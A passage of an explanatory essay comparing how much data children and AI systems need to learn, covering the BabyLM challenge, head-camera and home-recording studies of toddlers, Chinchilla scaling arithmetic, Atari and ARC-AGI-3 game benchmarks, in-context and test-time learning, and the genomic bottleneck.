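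*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of the 2023 round did better on these tests than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on about two trillion tokens, 20,000 times the larger ration. This is good evidence that a network can learn most English grammar without trillions of words. It doesn't show that the small models could replace Llama 2, because the tests measure grammar and fairly simple understanding, and hardly cover most of what people use a large model for.

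*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between how much computation teams used and how well they scored, even though every team had the same number of words. The organisers also added a track for models that learn from pictures as well as text, but no entry in it beat the organisers' baseline models.

The rules now let a model go over its text ten times and set no limit on computation, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). In the 2025 round, the winner on standard language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words rather than by predicting the next one. Its designers, Edman and Fraser, changed which words were hidden as training went on. Other strong entries, including a 2024 model by Charpentier and Samuel, combined hidden-word and next-word prediction.

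Filling in gaps probably helps because each sentence provides more problems to train on. A model that predicts the next word gets the same ten problems every time it reads a given ten-word sentence. Hiding two words at a time gives 45 different versions of the sentence, so the model can read it many times and still get new problems. The extra problems contain no new facts, but they make it harder for the model to succeed by memorising the answers.

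The fourth round, in 2026, keeps both word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Researchers also held a separate ChineseBabyLM challenge (2026). Results from other languages should help show whether the winning methods work for language in general or only for English.

Frank worried from the start that BabyLM might underestimate what a network can do, because even the best design might fail without the kind of conversation children have about things in front of them. The largest collection of such conversations is too small to train a language model. To get around this, researchers have had a large model write millions of simple stories using a small child's vocabulary, and small models trained on the stories became surprisingly competent. But the large model could write suitable stories only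 because it had already been trained on a vast amount of text, so this mostly shifts the need for data from the small model to the large one. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes a BabyLM track with a similar problem, in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one.

### Recordings of real childhoods

Children don't learn to talk by reading Wikipedia, so some researchers have trained networks on what a particular child saw and heard. MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024) describes an experiment by Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University. A boy called Sam wore a head camera on and off from the age of six months until just after his second birthday, and it recorded 61 hours, or about 1% of the time he was awake. The researchers paired 600,000 frames from the video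 with 37,500 transcribed utterances by his parents and other people in the room.

Their network converts each frame into a list of numbers, and each utterance into another. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and utterance occurred together, and less alike if they didn't. Many of the pairs are misleading. In one, Sam is looking at a shape sorter while a parent talks about a string. But a ball is more likely to be in view when somebody says "ball" than at other times, and over thousands of pairs this is enough for the network to connect the word with the object.

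The network picked the right object from four pictures 62% of the time, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*. Guessing would have scored 25%. This is impressive for a network trained on a hundredth of a toddler's waking hours, and it weakens the argument that children could never work out what words refer to without built-in assumptions. However, the network's task was much easier than Sam's. Its transcripts marked where each word began and ended, which a child has to work out from a continuous stream of sound, and it didn't learn to speak. Most children understand about 300 words by the age of two, Scientific American reports.

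Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues at Princeton collected far more data for *The Richness of Experience* (2026). They put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day over each child's first 1,000 days. They have modelled eight of the children so far. After removing everything that wasn't speech near the child, they had between 1,900 and 6,600 hours of audio per child, containing 6 to 27 million words. The highest total is at least 800,000 words a month, which fits Frank's upper estimate of a million.

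The researchers trained a separate network for each child, starting from random weights and going through the recordings in order, one day at a time. One part of the network sorted every 20 milliseconds of sound into one of 512 categories that it developed during training, and another part learned to predict which category came next. The researchers counted a word as learned once the network could confidently predict its sounds in 15 different places.

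The networks learned an average of 37.5 of the 39 speech sounds of English within about 12 to 15 months of simulated time. The researchers compared the networks' vocabularies with a standard checklist of 649 common words, which parents use to mark the words their child knows. The network for a girl they call Coral had learned nearly all the words on the list by 24 months, along with thousands of others.

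| Share of Coral's daily speech | Checklist words the network learned by 24 months |
|---|---|
| 10% | none |
| 30% | 80 |
| 70% | about 90% of the full result |
| 100% | nearly all 649 |

Hearing each day's speech once was not enough for the network, even at about ten million words a year, and it still learned poorly with up to five exposures. It needed 25 to 30, which the researchers provided by replaying speech, mostly from recent days, at the end of each simulated day. They compare this to the way a sleeping brain reactivates recent experiences. By 14 months, the simulated child hears eight hours of speech a day, so 24 replays would last 192 hours at normal speed. A toddler who sleeps for 12 hours would have to replay the speech 16 times as fast as she heard it. Neuroscientists have recorded replay in sleeping brains, but their recordings are far from showing that infants replay whole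 days of speech on this scale.

The networks' vocabularies also grew at about the same pace as the children's, with an average timing error of 22 days. I put little weight on this, because the researchers fitted several settings to each child. They chose the batch size so that a network would reach about 100,000 updates at the age when the child understood 50 words. They set a switch that controls when word learning gets going by the age at which the child knew about half the checklist, and they picked the number of replays that best matched the child's progress. The amount of speech the networks needed is more informative than their timing.

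The networks also had an easier job than the children. Raviv and colleagues transcribed the original sound and replaced it with a speech program reading the transcripts in eight clear female voices, without background noise. More importantly, a child who knows the word "ball" knows what a ball is, whereas for the network the word is just a predictable sequence of sounds. According to *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026), a Russian report on the study's publication in *Science*, the team plans to add gestures and facial expressions.

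Training a network on 30 months of a child's life took 42 hours on a single H100 chip, about 500 times as fast as the child lived through them. An H100 does about as many operations per second as Cotra estimates the brain does, so the network also used at most about one five-hundredth of the computation that the child's brain did. But it learned only a tiny part of what a child learns in 30 months.

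In a third project, researchers from Meta, Stanford, the University of Tokyo and the École Normale Supérieure used about 1,000 hours of head-camera video from many children to create the EgoBabyVLM Challenge. Yeniçağ's *En gelişmiş yapay zekâlar bile öğrenmede bir bebeğin gerisinde kalıyor* reports that models that do well on tidy image collections did much worse than expected on this messy footage. The article also cites the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, whose view fits the other results well. He thinks BabyLM has shown that a model can learn grammar from limited data, but that current networks get stuck on common sense, physical reasoning and social relationships.

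The size of the gap therefore depends largely on the skill. A network can learn to recognise the sounds of words from the same speech as a child if it is trained on it 25 times. It needs roughly as much language as a teenager has heard to learn grammar, and possibly less. The factor of 100,000 applies to the broad abilities of frontier models, which nobody has reproduced with anything close to the amount of language a child receives.

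### Counting what children see

One popular explanation is that text is the wrong thing to count. Yann LeCun, who wrote the comparison of AI systems and infants with Dupoux and Malik, has argued in talks that children get an enormous amount of data through their eyes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte per second:

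$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \times 2 \times 10^{6}\ \text{bytes/s} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

At about three bytes per token, DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens come to 1e14 bytes. By this count, a four-year-old has received slightly more data than the model.

A byte from the eye is usually much less useful than a byte of text. A baby looking at a blank wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes, nearly all of which she could have predicted from the first second. Patel converts everything a person senses by adulthood into tokens and gets tens to hundreds of billions. Continuing LeCun's count to the age of 18 gives about 5e14 bytes. At three bytes per token, that is more than a hundred times even the high end of Patel's range. The two estimates are so far apart because there is no agreed way to decide how much of what we see is useful. If a person takes in 100 billion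 tokens by adulthood, DeepSeek-V4 has still had 330 times as much data.

Patel's main reply is that blind people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This is a strong answer to LeCun's calculation, which counts only bytes that pass through the optic nerve, because a child born blind learns to talk and reason without any of them. It is a weaker answer to the general idea that the senses help, because a blind child can still handle a cup, hear it break and feel the water on the floor. Perhaps any one rich source of experience is enough.

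He makes a similar argument about deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading. He says they take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, but he gives no count. This argument is less convincing because sign languages are full languages, and a deaf child with signing parents may get about as much language as a hearing child does.

Machine experiments so far haven't settled the question either. The entries in BabyLM's picture track didn't benefit from images, but this may reflect the limits of 2024 methods more than the value of seeing. Vision probably does help a child learn what words mean. Sam's network could connect the word "ball" to balls, while a model trained only on the same transcripts could only have learned which words tend to appear near "ball".

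### Talking back

Children also take part in the conversations they learn from. Frank lists this as one of three possible explanations, alongside the senses and what children inherit from evolution. Adults simplify their speech for children and talk about whatever the child is looking at. Caroline Rowland and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that children build up language actively through social interaction and bodily experience. Frank also cites Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist who thinks children use their experiences to build and revise theories about the world, much as scientists do.

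A learner who can choose what to find out may need far less data. Suppose a toddler knows the names of 90 of the 100 objects in a room. If her father names objects at random, only one name in ten is new to her. If she points at objects she can't name and asks about them, every answer teaches her a word, so she learns ten times as fast. Once she knows 99, asking is a hundred times as efficient. A model can't choose its pretraining text, and by the end of training it already predicts much of that text well.

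This could account for a good part of the gap, but there are reasons to doubt that it explains most of the difference. Frank's lower estimate is for children who hear a tenth as much speech as others, and they still learn their language and can pick up the rules of a new board game at school. The Princeton networks learned the sounds of thousands of words without anyone responding to them. Adults also learn a lot by reading, which is about as one-sided as pretraining.

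Frank's evidence that interaction helps is that chatbots became much more useful after developers trained them on people's reactions to their answers. But those models had already been trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of text, so their improvement at conversation doesn't show that interaction could have replaced that text.

### Would a bigger model need less text?

A human brain has at least 1e14 synapses, and Patel puts today's frontier models at about 5e12 parameters. Larger models do learn more from each token, so perhaps machines need so much text only because they are too small. A formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 while developing a model called Chinchilla makes it possible to estimate how much size could help:

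$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The fitted exponents were $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

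The computation for training is proportional to $N \times D$. A developer who wants the lowest loss for a given amount of computation can make the model 1% larger by using 1% less data. This lowers the second term by $\alpha$ percent of its value and raises the third by $\beta$ percent of its value. At the best balance the two changes cancel out:

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

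So the loss from limited size is $\beta/\alpha$, or 0.82, times the loss from limited data. With infinitely many parameters, the loss from limited size would disappear. The developer could then cut the data until the loss from limited data was 1.82 times as large as before, and the total would be unchanged. If $D'$ is the new amount of data,

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} = 1.82^{3.57} \approx 8.5$$

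Unlimited size would therefore reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 8.5.

| Increase in parameters | Reduction in data at the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times |
| 20 times (Patel's model to a brain) | 4.5 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times |

The full factor would reduce DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens to 3.9 trillion, which is still 19,000 times what Patel thinks a person gets. With DeepMind's fitted constants, the formula gives a loss of about 3.6 for an infinitely large model trained on 200 million tokens, roughly Patel's figure for a person. It gives about 1.9 for Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion. On average, the first model's uncertainty about the next token would be equivalent to a choice among 38 equally likely tokens, and Chinchilla's to a choice among seven.

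The 8.5 figure rests on several assumptions, and the most important for real models is that the developer started from the best balance of size and data. Companies often train smaller models on more text than that balance calls for, because small models are cheaper to run for customers. If a model had a tenth of the ideal number of parameters for its data, the loss from limited size would be larger, and removing it would cut the data needed by a factor of about 40. The gap between children and models would still be a factor of thousands.

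The exact exponents matter less. If both were 0.3, the factor would be $2^{1/0.3}$, or about 10, and if both were 0.35 it would be about 7. For size alone to cut the text needed a thousandfold, both would have to be about 0.1, far below anything DeepMind's data suggest. The formula could also be wrong for models much larger than those used to fit it, which had at most about 16 billion parameters. It has no term for memorisation either, which can happen when an enormous network is trained on little text.

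A deeper limitation is that the formula describes only one kind of learner, a transformer that reads each token about once and learns by ordinary gradient descent. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. I think that's right, but developers can also change the curve for machines by training them differently. The Princeton networks and BabyLM models already break the formula's assumptions by training on the same material many times.

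### Getting more from the same text

For most of the history of language models, text was plentiful and computation was scarce, so developers had little reason to study how models could learn more from less text. That is changing because the computation available for training grows much faster than the supply of text. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how a developer should train a model if the amount of text were fixed and computation were unlimited.

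They limited the training text to 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for how many a person encounters by adulthood. They trained on the text repeatedly, made the models larger, and used regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting the quirks of its training examples. With enough regularisation, larger models kept improving instead of memorising the text. They then trained several models independently and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling.

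Averaging helps because the models make different mistakes. Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8. Their losses are 1.61 and 0.22, an average of 0.92. If we average the probabilities instead, the token gets 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the two losses, and it is lower whenever the models disagree.

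With everything combined, the method needed 5.17 times less data than the baseline, so ordinary training would need about a billion tokens to match what the method could do with 200 million. This is a projection based on the estimated loss that the method would approach with ever larger models and ensembles. A company wouldn't have to run the whole ensemble for its customers, because a single model one-eighth its size, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit from ensembling. When a pretrained model was trained further on mathematical text, these methods needed 17.5 times less data than ordinary continued training.

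Ensembling is relevant to parallel trial and error because the models are independent and can all train at the same time. It uses extra machines to save data without taking more time, whereas larger batches use them to save time and, beyond the critical batch size, waste data. The 5.17 gain shouldn't be multiplied by the 8.5 from the Chinchilla formula, because a good part of it already comes from using larger models.

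Later work has looked for other ways to use more computation to make up for having less text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* tests networks that pass text through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Kfir Dolev, Yoav Levine and colleagues went further and started with no real data, according to Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*. One of their models writes short programs that produce sequences of symbols, and another learns to predict the next symbol. The first gets feedback on how much its sequences help the second to learn, so it gradually gets better at producing useful ones.

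The more computation the researchers spent on this, the better the second model became at predicting text, music, images and DNA, none of which it had seen in training. It also learned faster when they later trained it on real data. This is a little like the way evolution prepares a child's brain before the child hears any words. The models were small, and the researchers stress that such practice can't teach a system facts about the world. A model could learn from it that sequences tend to have patterns, but it would still need real data to learn that the English word for a round toy is "ball".

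## How quickly people and machines learn new games and tasks

A person can learn a video game in an afternoon, so researchers can give people and machines the same game and compare how much play each needs to learn it. This comparison is cleaner than the one for language because every game has a score and both players face the same rules.

### From 38 days of play to two hours

In 2015 DeepMind published results for DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari 2600 games using only the screen image and the score. DQN played 200 million frames of each game, which at 60 frames a second is about 926 hours, or 38 days of continuous play. DeepMind compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. With over 460 times as much practice, DQN reached at least three quarters of the tester's score on more than half of the games.

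Other researchers then asked what a program could learn in the tester's two hours. In the Atari 100k benchmark, a program gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so this is just under two hours of play, a five-hundredth of what DQN had. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) gives the usual way to score the result:

$$\frac{\text{program's score} - \text{random play's score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random play's score}}$$

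Random play scores 0, and a person with two hours of practice scores 1. EfficientZero, the system in that paper, was the first to exceed the human level overall, according to *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (2024).

EfficientZero's main advantage was a learned world model of each game. SimPLe, the program that came with the benchmark, had already practised on the predictions of such a model. EfficientZero also used its model to search ahead before each move, much as AlphaGo Zero searched with the real rules of Go. A real move shows the outcome of only one choice, but a program with a model can also estimate the outcomes of the others without using up any of its two hours.

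*Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) introduced BBF, which scores slightly higher than EfficientZero without a learned model or search and runs at least four times as fast. It relies on a larger network and on replay, storing past play and training on it repeatedly. BBF makes eight weight updates for every action in the game. With 32 stored moments per update, it uses each moment about 256 times on average, whereas DQN used each about eight times. A large network that trains this much on so little play tends to remain too strongly influenced by its earliest experience, so BBF resets part of its weights at intervals and relearns from the stored play.

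A program can reach the "human-level" score of 1 while playing some games badly, because the usual summary leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) compared BBF with newer variants, including one that combines it with an ensemble of networks. On the game Alien, random play gets 185 points and the human 7,128. BBF got 1,092, or 13% on the normalised scale. The best variant got 1,205, or 15%, but its results varied so much between runs that the improvement may be due to chance. On Amidar, the best variant reached 16%.

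BBF does noticeably worse on 29 Atari games outside the 26-game benchmark, but so does DQN, whose designers never used the benchmark. This suggests that those 29 games are harder, and that BBF's designers did not tune it too closely to the benchmark.

### What people bring to a new game

Before his two hours with the game, the tester had spent years learning that things fall and that ladders are for climbing, and had then played other games for a living. BBF starts with random weights and has to learn from the pixels that there are objects at all.

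Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people learn a game. They made versions of a simple game that hid different kinds of visual information but left the underlying game unchanged. People solved the original in about two minutes, but took more than 20 when the changes made some of their prior knowledge useless.

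The most important knowledge was very general. Recognising a key or a ladder helped people, but it helped more to pick out objects as the things worth attending to, and to assume that things that look alike behave alike. A player who learns that one spike is deadly then avoids all the others, but if every spike looks different, she has to learn about each one separately.

A good part of the human advantage on Atari, perhaps a factor of ten, comes from what people know before they start. Even the hardest version of the experiment couldn't remove all of this knowledge, because adults still knew that pressing buttons does something and that a game has a goal. Twenty minutes is therefore an underestimate of how long a person without such knowledge would need.

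### Games that nobody has seen before

The ARC Prize Foundation built a benchmark in which neither people nor machines can rely on the more specific kinds of knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games that have no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and that avoid conventions such as green meaning "go". Players can still use what the designers call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, bounce and block one another. Core knowledge includes the concept of an object, which Dubey and colleagues found very important.

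A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries.

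The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If people complete a level in $h$ actions and the machine takes $a$, its score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A machine that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. One that takes ten times as many would score 1%, but the testers stop it at five times the human number. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. Only actions in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

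The human number comes from members of the public in San Francisco with no special training. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished every level. For each level, $h$ is roughly the median among those who completed it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that somebody solved each game, not that a typical person solves all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

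When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. A model that completes only the tutorial level of a five-level game, as efficiently as people do, scores 6.7% on that game. If it did this in about one game out of 13 and scored nothing on the rest, its total would be 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* record how quickly this changed.

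| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

### Why one model has two scores

A harness is the software that shows the model each screen and passes its actions to the game. The two harnesses in the table differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record gets too long, the system replaces the older part with a summary. OpenAI calls this compaction.

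OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. It could still read its past moves and brief notes, but the oldest part of this record disappeared once it passed 175,000 characters, enough for at most about 42 full screens of 4,096 cells each. When the model's reasoning was retained and compaction was used, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text.

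Astra's results also suggest that memory matters more than how long the model thinks before each move. It scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Oddly, "none" also beat "low" in the Standard harness, by 35.2% to 17.5%. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

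The Provider Adapter harness is probably the fairer comparison with people, since the human testers could remember their earlier moves. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies because it treats every model the same. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, sees "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts this if they disclose the settings and the cost. Comparing scores across harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7%.

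By November 2026, other companies had caught up. ARC Prize lists 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The list doesn't give the harness used for each score, so these figures shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

Astra, run at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even when they eventually succeeded. This was still true of brute-force search programs, but not of Astra, which built a compact description of each game's rules and then planned with it.

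Counting actions favours a learner that thinks for a long time before each one. The testers earned $5 for every game they finished and nothing extra for finishing in few moves, so they had little reason to stop and think when they could press a key and see what happened. But the models didn't know how they would be scored either. Astra's efficiency was also expensive. Its run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while the testers cost about $13 per game they attempted. Astra resembles the baker with the computer model in the bakers' example, who needs few loaves and a lot of arithmetic.

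### Fast learning without changing the weights

DQN, EfficientZero and BBF learn a game by changing their weights. Astra uses in-context learning instead, so its weights stay fixed and everything it learns about a game is in its context, the text it currently has as input.

It may seem strange that a network with fixed weights can learn anything. Suppose developers train a network to predict coin tosses. Each training sequence comes from a new coin, and the coins' chances of landing heads are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The network can't memorise the coins, because it never sees the same one twice. The way to get the lowest loss is to estimate each coin's chance from the tosses so far. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the best prediction for the next one is

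$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

If training succeeds, the weights encode a procedure that does approximately this. Weight updates, the slow outer loop, may need millions of tosses to produce the procedure. The network can then use it as a fast inner loop to estimate the bias of a new coin from a few dozen tosses.

The inner loop is also limited by its training. Suppose a second network was trained only on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and both networks then see a coin that has landed heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. The first network predicts a 60% chance of heads. The second has learned that every coin is one of two kinds, so it predicts 80%, and seeing more tosses of the same coin will never bring its prediction closer to 60%.

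DeepMind demonstrated this on a much larger scale in 2023. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, by the company's Adaptive Agents Team, describes AdA, an agent that acts in simulated three-dimensional worlds. Many of its tasks have hidden rules. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, they vanish and a purple cube appears. The agent has to find out by experiment which objects to combine. It gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds each, and it keeps its memory when the world resets after each trial.

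AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. It saw every fourth frame of a world that ran at 30 frames a second, so its training amounted to about 420 years of experience. An automatic curriculum picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for its current ability. After training, it could learn a new task within minutes. It tried combinations of objects in its first trials, and became more efficient at carrying out the solution once it had found it.

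The team compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks that AdA had not trained on. Both improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly. Their scores are harder to compare because the human players complained of lag. AdA also failed at some tasks that people could solve. In one, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, which almost never came up in training. Like the second coin network, AdA learned quickly only within the range of tasks it had practised.

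Agents that trained on 25 billion different tasks did better on new ones than agents of the same size that trained on 200 million, especially on the tasks where scores were lowest. Memory design also mattered. Networks that could retrieve information from particular past moments adapted, but a standard recurrent network, which compresses all its past input into one fixed-size summary, did not.

### When the context ends

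AdA's memory is wiped when a set of trials ends, so if it is given the same task again, it has to explore from the beginning, even if it had learned the task well. A child who learns a game can usually still play it days later.

Language models have the same problem, but they can write things down. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG, in which it could write and run its own code. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, then one to predict where the patrols would go. A later session could reuse such files if somebody kept them. But this is more like giving a new player the last player's notebook than like remembering, because the model has to find and read the right notes each time and can't use anything it didn't write down.

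The alternative is to keep changing the weights after training. Entrants in ARC Prize's competitions have done this on a small scale since 2024, with a technique called test-time training. Each of the earlier ARC puzzles contains a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Before answering, the program briefly trains on those pairs. Three pairs are very little data, but rotating and reflecting them gives 24, and swapping colours gives many more. The technique helped one entrant score 53.5% on the first set of puzzles in 2024. In 2025 a team from Nvidia won with 24% on a harder set, using a model with only four billion parameters. These programs learn each puzzle quickly, but they typically discard the weight changes afterwards, so they don't build up knowledge from one puzzle to the next.

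Making the changes last is harder. In 2025 researchers at MIT introduced SEAL, in which a language model reads a passage and writes its own training material about it. Reinforcement learning rewards the material that most improves the model after it trains on it. Without the passage in view, the model then answered 47.0% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it learned more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. This is the forgetting that Erden described. The usual remedy is to mix in old examples, so every small lesson requires repeating many old ones. Companies also have practical reasons to leave the weights unchanged, because one set can serve millions of customers and a company's safety tests apply only to the weights it tested.

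### Quick learners or well-practised ones?

The ARC-AGI-3 results could mean that machines now learn new tasks about as quickly as people do, or that they have practised on so many similar tasks that little in the new ones is unfamiliar to them.

The foundation made the second argument about its own older puzzles. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this until the model has seen millions. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own code for colours, in which 3 stands for green, although nobody had given it the code or mentioned the benchmark, so it had evidently seen many of these puzzles in training. Some smaller models also fit this pattern. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on the first set of puzzles but only 2.55% on the games, although smaller models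 may also have trouble with long sequences of moves.

The designers tried to prevent the same thing from happening to the games by giving the private ones, on which the scores are based, different mechanics from the 25 public ones. They also compared two public games to see whether special preparation carries over. A harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one of the two but left it at 0.0% on the other.

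Practice on thousands of invented games might explain the gains, though, and the companies don't publish enough about their training to rule it out. Anthropic hasn't explained the jump to 30.2%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. One would expect a rise from 0.50% to 99.9% in six months, even across different harnesses, if developers had started to train for this kind of game, but also if models had crossed some threshold in general ability. OpenAI offers a little evidence of such a threshold from outside the benchmark. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. However, the game is a sequel, and people have written a great deal about the original.

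The two readings are more compatible than they seem. AdA did learn new tasks quickly, and it could do so because it had practised on billions of others. People also draw on earlier practice, which is why Dubey and colleagues could slow them down tenfold by changing how a game looked. The practical question is how much a new task can differ from earlier ones before fast learning fails. For frontier models, nobody outside the companies can measure this without knowing what was in the training data.

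The first reading is now well supported for short games with fixed rules and a definite end, which Astra learns from no more experience than people need. ARC Prize doesn't claim that this makes Astra generally intelligent, and notes that its games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Most of the games take a person only a few minutes, but a new job can take months to learn. Over those months, a model with fixed weights depends on its notes for everything a person would remember.

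## What children inherit from evolution and models from human text

People pick up a new game quickly partly because of what they have learned since birth and partly because of the brains they were born with. A language model starts with random weights but then trains on text that millions of people wrote. Any comparison of speeds depends on whether we match this pretraining with evolution or with childhood. If we match it with evolution, a model does in three months what took evolution a billion years. If we match it with childhood, the model is only 72 times as fast, and we have to compare evolution with something else.

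### Why a genome can't list a brain's connections

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it can hold two bits:

$$3 \times 10^{9} \times 2 = 6 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bits} \approx 0.75\ \text{gigabytes}$$

*Lost in translation* estimates that the genome can hold about as much information as an old compact disc. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and storing just one bit for each, which the paper calls implausibly low, would take nearly 17,000 times the genome's capacity. The paper concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone, because the genome has no room to specify it.

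The gap is larger still if the genome has to specify which neurons each synapse connects. Picking one target out of 1e11 neurons takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7e15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Much of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain. If selection maintains about a tenth of the genome, as is commonly estimated, that part holds about 75 megabytes for the whole body.

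Small animals don't have this problem. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, point out that the worm *C. elegans* has a genome of about 2e8 bits and only 302 neurons. A table of all 91,204 possible connections, at one bit each, would take up less than a two-thousandth of the genome. Evolution could therefore have encoded a worm's wiring diagram directly in its genes, but not a person's.

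### What fits in a genome

A genome can hold rules for building a brain. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Other rules depend on molecules on the surfaces of cells, which a growing nerve fibre can follow to its target. Rules can also repeat a useful circuit thousands of times, as many neuroscientists think happens in the neocortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain. A mutation in such a rule can alter millions of connections at once. Erden and Faltings (2025) argue in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* that such organised development helps to explain rapid evolutionary change, and that today's neural networks lack anything like it.

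A genome can also specify how connections should change with experience. A separate learning rule for every connection would take up as much space as the connections themselves. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) avoids this by giving each neuron a few numbers and calculating each connection's rule from the numbers of the two neurons it joins. A fully connected network of 100,000 neurons has ten billion connections, but its learning rules would need only hundreds of thousands of numbers.

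Drives can be even more compact. Dupoux and colleagues say that the newborn preference for faces is a preference for a dark T shape on a light background. A picture of a T on a ten-by-ten grid of black or white squares takes 100 bits. A baby with this preference will spend many hours looking at faces, and can learn the rest from them.

### Zador's case for innate structure

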